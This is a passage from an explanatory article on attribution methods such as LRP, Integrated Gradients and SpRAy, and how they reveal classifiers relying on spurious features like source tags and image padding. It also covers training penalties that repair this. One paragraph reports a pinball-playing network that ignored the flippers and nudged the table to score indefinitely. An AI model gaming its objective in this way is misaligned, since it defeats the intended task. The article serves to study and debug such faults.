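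Sundararajan and colleagues present this as an undesirable correlation but don't report replacing the name and rerunning the network, which would take one forward pass. The predicted type might well stay the same, because the question also begins with "did", so the useful measurement is the change in the raw score for "yes/no". Whether a method that needs less computation would have highlighted the name is harder to guess than in the chemistry case, because no symmetry guarantees that the methods agree.

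### Sorting thousands of maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known faults found with a one-pass method. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers used LRP to look for classifiers that get the right answer in a similar way.

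They compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. Both recognised horses well. The neural network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision and barely affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

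Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) so that a person can examine a few groups of similar maps instead of thousands of individual ones. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every image of interest, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups them by spectral clustering. The clustering links similar maps into a graph and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the maps formed four separate groups, four eigenvalues would be zero and the next would be positive. Real groups overlap, so SpRAy uses a large jump between successive eigenvalues to estimate the number of groups.

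SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs. One showed horses and riders, and another showed hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two showed the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded other photographs at the edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 labels by hand without noticing this.

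The maps already contained the evidence, so the researchers needed a better way to read many maps together rather than a more accurate attribution method. LRP helps with this because it takes little compute, although 50-step IG would also have been practical on this dataset. IG would need about 500,000 gradients, or 13 minutes at the rate Myana and colleagues measured on an A100. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered LRP maps, so their results don't show whether gradient or IG maps would form equally clear groups.

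In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) gave SpRAy a harder test, using it to separate images in which an artefact pointed to the correct label from the few in which it didn't. They found that it struggled when the features were complex or one group was very small. Small groups are a serious problem because those few images are often the ones that would expose the fault.

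LRP maps also revealed an odd strategy in a network trained to play a pinball video game. As training went on, the maps stopped highlighting the flippers and concentrated on a few scoring switches. Lapuschkin and colleagues then examined the games and found that the network never used the flippers. It nudged the table to roll the ball back and forth over a switch and score indefinitely, whereas a real pinball machine would end the game after a few such nudges.

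### The faults nobody reports

These cases prove that attributions can lead people to real faults, but not how often they do. Suppose an engineer runs IG on 20 faulty models and finds two of the faults. The engineer's report would omit the other 18, because the engineer doesn't know about them, and it would look as impressive as a report on two faults from a method that had found all 20. The aeroplane padding case is unusual because the researchers missed the fault, later found it another way, and reported both the miss and the discovery.

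None of the cases shows the same fault with both IG and a one-pass method, so they aren't evidence that IG's extra gradients were necessary, or that IG would have failed where LRP succeeded. The argument about symmetry suggests that the gradient would have been enough for the chemistry network, but nobody ran that comparison. Delzer and Bender mention well-known medical examples, such as a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in X-rays, but don't compare how well different attribution methods would have exposed these faults.

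The strength of the evidence in each case depends less on the attribution method than on how the researchers followed it up. For the source tag and the padding, they changed the suspected feature and saw the output change. For the chemistry network, they found the cause in the architecture. The "charles" case is weaker because it depends on the attribution alone.

### Training a network not to use a feature

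Once an engineer knows that a network relies on the wrong feature, attributions can also help with the repair. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training loss that discourages large gradients on features a person has marked as irrelevant. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if feature $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise. If $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of label $k$, the penalty is

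$$\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^{2},$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Features with $A_{nd} = 0$ drop out, so the network can still respond freely to them. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features instead of enlarging those on relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

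Training now requires an attribution for every example at every step, and the software has to differentiate through that attribution to update the weights. This makes a one-pass method far more attractive than it is for examining a single photograph. On a laptop, a gradient explanation for a handwritten digit took 0.000045 seconds, while LIME took 1.54 seconds. One pass through 60,000 training images would take about 3 seconds with the gradient and 26 hours with LIME. IG would fall between the two, but Hesse and colleagues found that computing many gradients per example makes training far slower. (*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) uses the abbreviation "IG" when it describes this penalty, but there it means the plain input gradient.)

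Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network scored when trained on ordinary digits.

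In a second test, they combined measurements of breast tumours with four unrelated measurements of iris flowers that also predicted the label. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. The gradient revealed this dependence on the flower measurements, whereas LIME found only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. With the penalty, removing the flower measurements barely changed accuracy.

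Saturation could let a network satisfy the penalty while still using the feature, but the penalty partly avoids this by using logarithms of probabilities. Take a classifier with two labels and raw scores $x$ and 0. At $x = 5$, the probability of the first label is 0.993 and its slope is only 0.007, so a penalty on that slope would almost vanish. The slope of the summed logarithms is $1 - 2 \times 0.993 \approx -0.99$, so the penalty stays large. Logarithms don't help if saturation occurs deeper in the network. If the raw score depends on a watermark $w$ through $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-w)$ and every training image has $w = 2$, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, although removing the watermark would change the output. After a repair, an engineer should therefore change the feature and rerun the network, as Ross and colleagues did in both tests.

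The penalty also requires someone to know which features are irrelevant. When no one does, Ross and colleagues train a network, then train another with a penalty on the features that had the largest gradients in the first. After several rounds, an expert compares the networks and chooses the one with the most sensible reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares. In later rounds, some networks began to use the squares again, so the expert's choice still matters.

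Adebayo and colleagues cite later work that extended the idea. Rieger and others found that penalising attributions during training can help a model avoid spurious correlations, and Erion and others reported similar benefits with Expected Gradients. A more recent variant, RR-ClArC, penalises the network's sensitivity along a direction in its internal activations that represents the artefact, so an engineer can target artefacts such as background blur that are hard to mark pixel by pixel.

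Delzer and Bender compared RR-ClArC with four other repair methods on image classifiers, using little training data and very strong spurious correlations. They didn't include Ross and colleagues' original penalty. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered images to the training data to break the link between the artefact and the label, was the most consistent. Bender helped invent that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

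They also found it hard to tune the repairs, because the validation images contained the same spurious correlation as the training images. If two of 200 validation images lack the artefact, accuracy on those two can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing the strength of a penalty. Ross and colleagues had anticipated this problem and recommend increasing the penalty strength $\lambda$ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary training loss, which doesn't require any images without the artefact.
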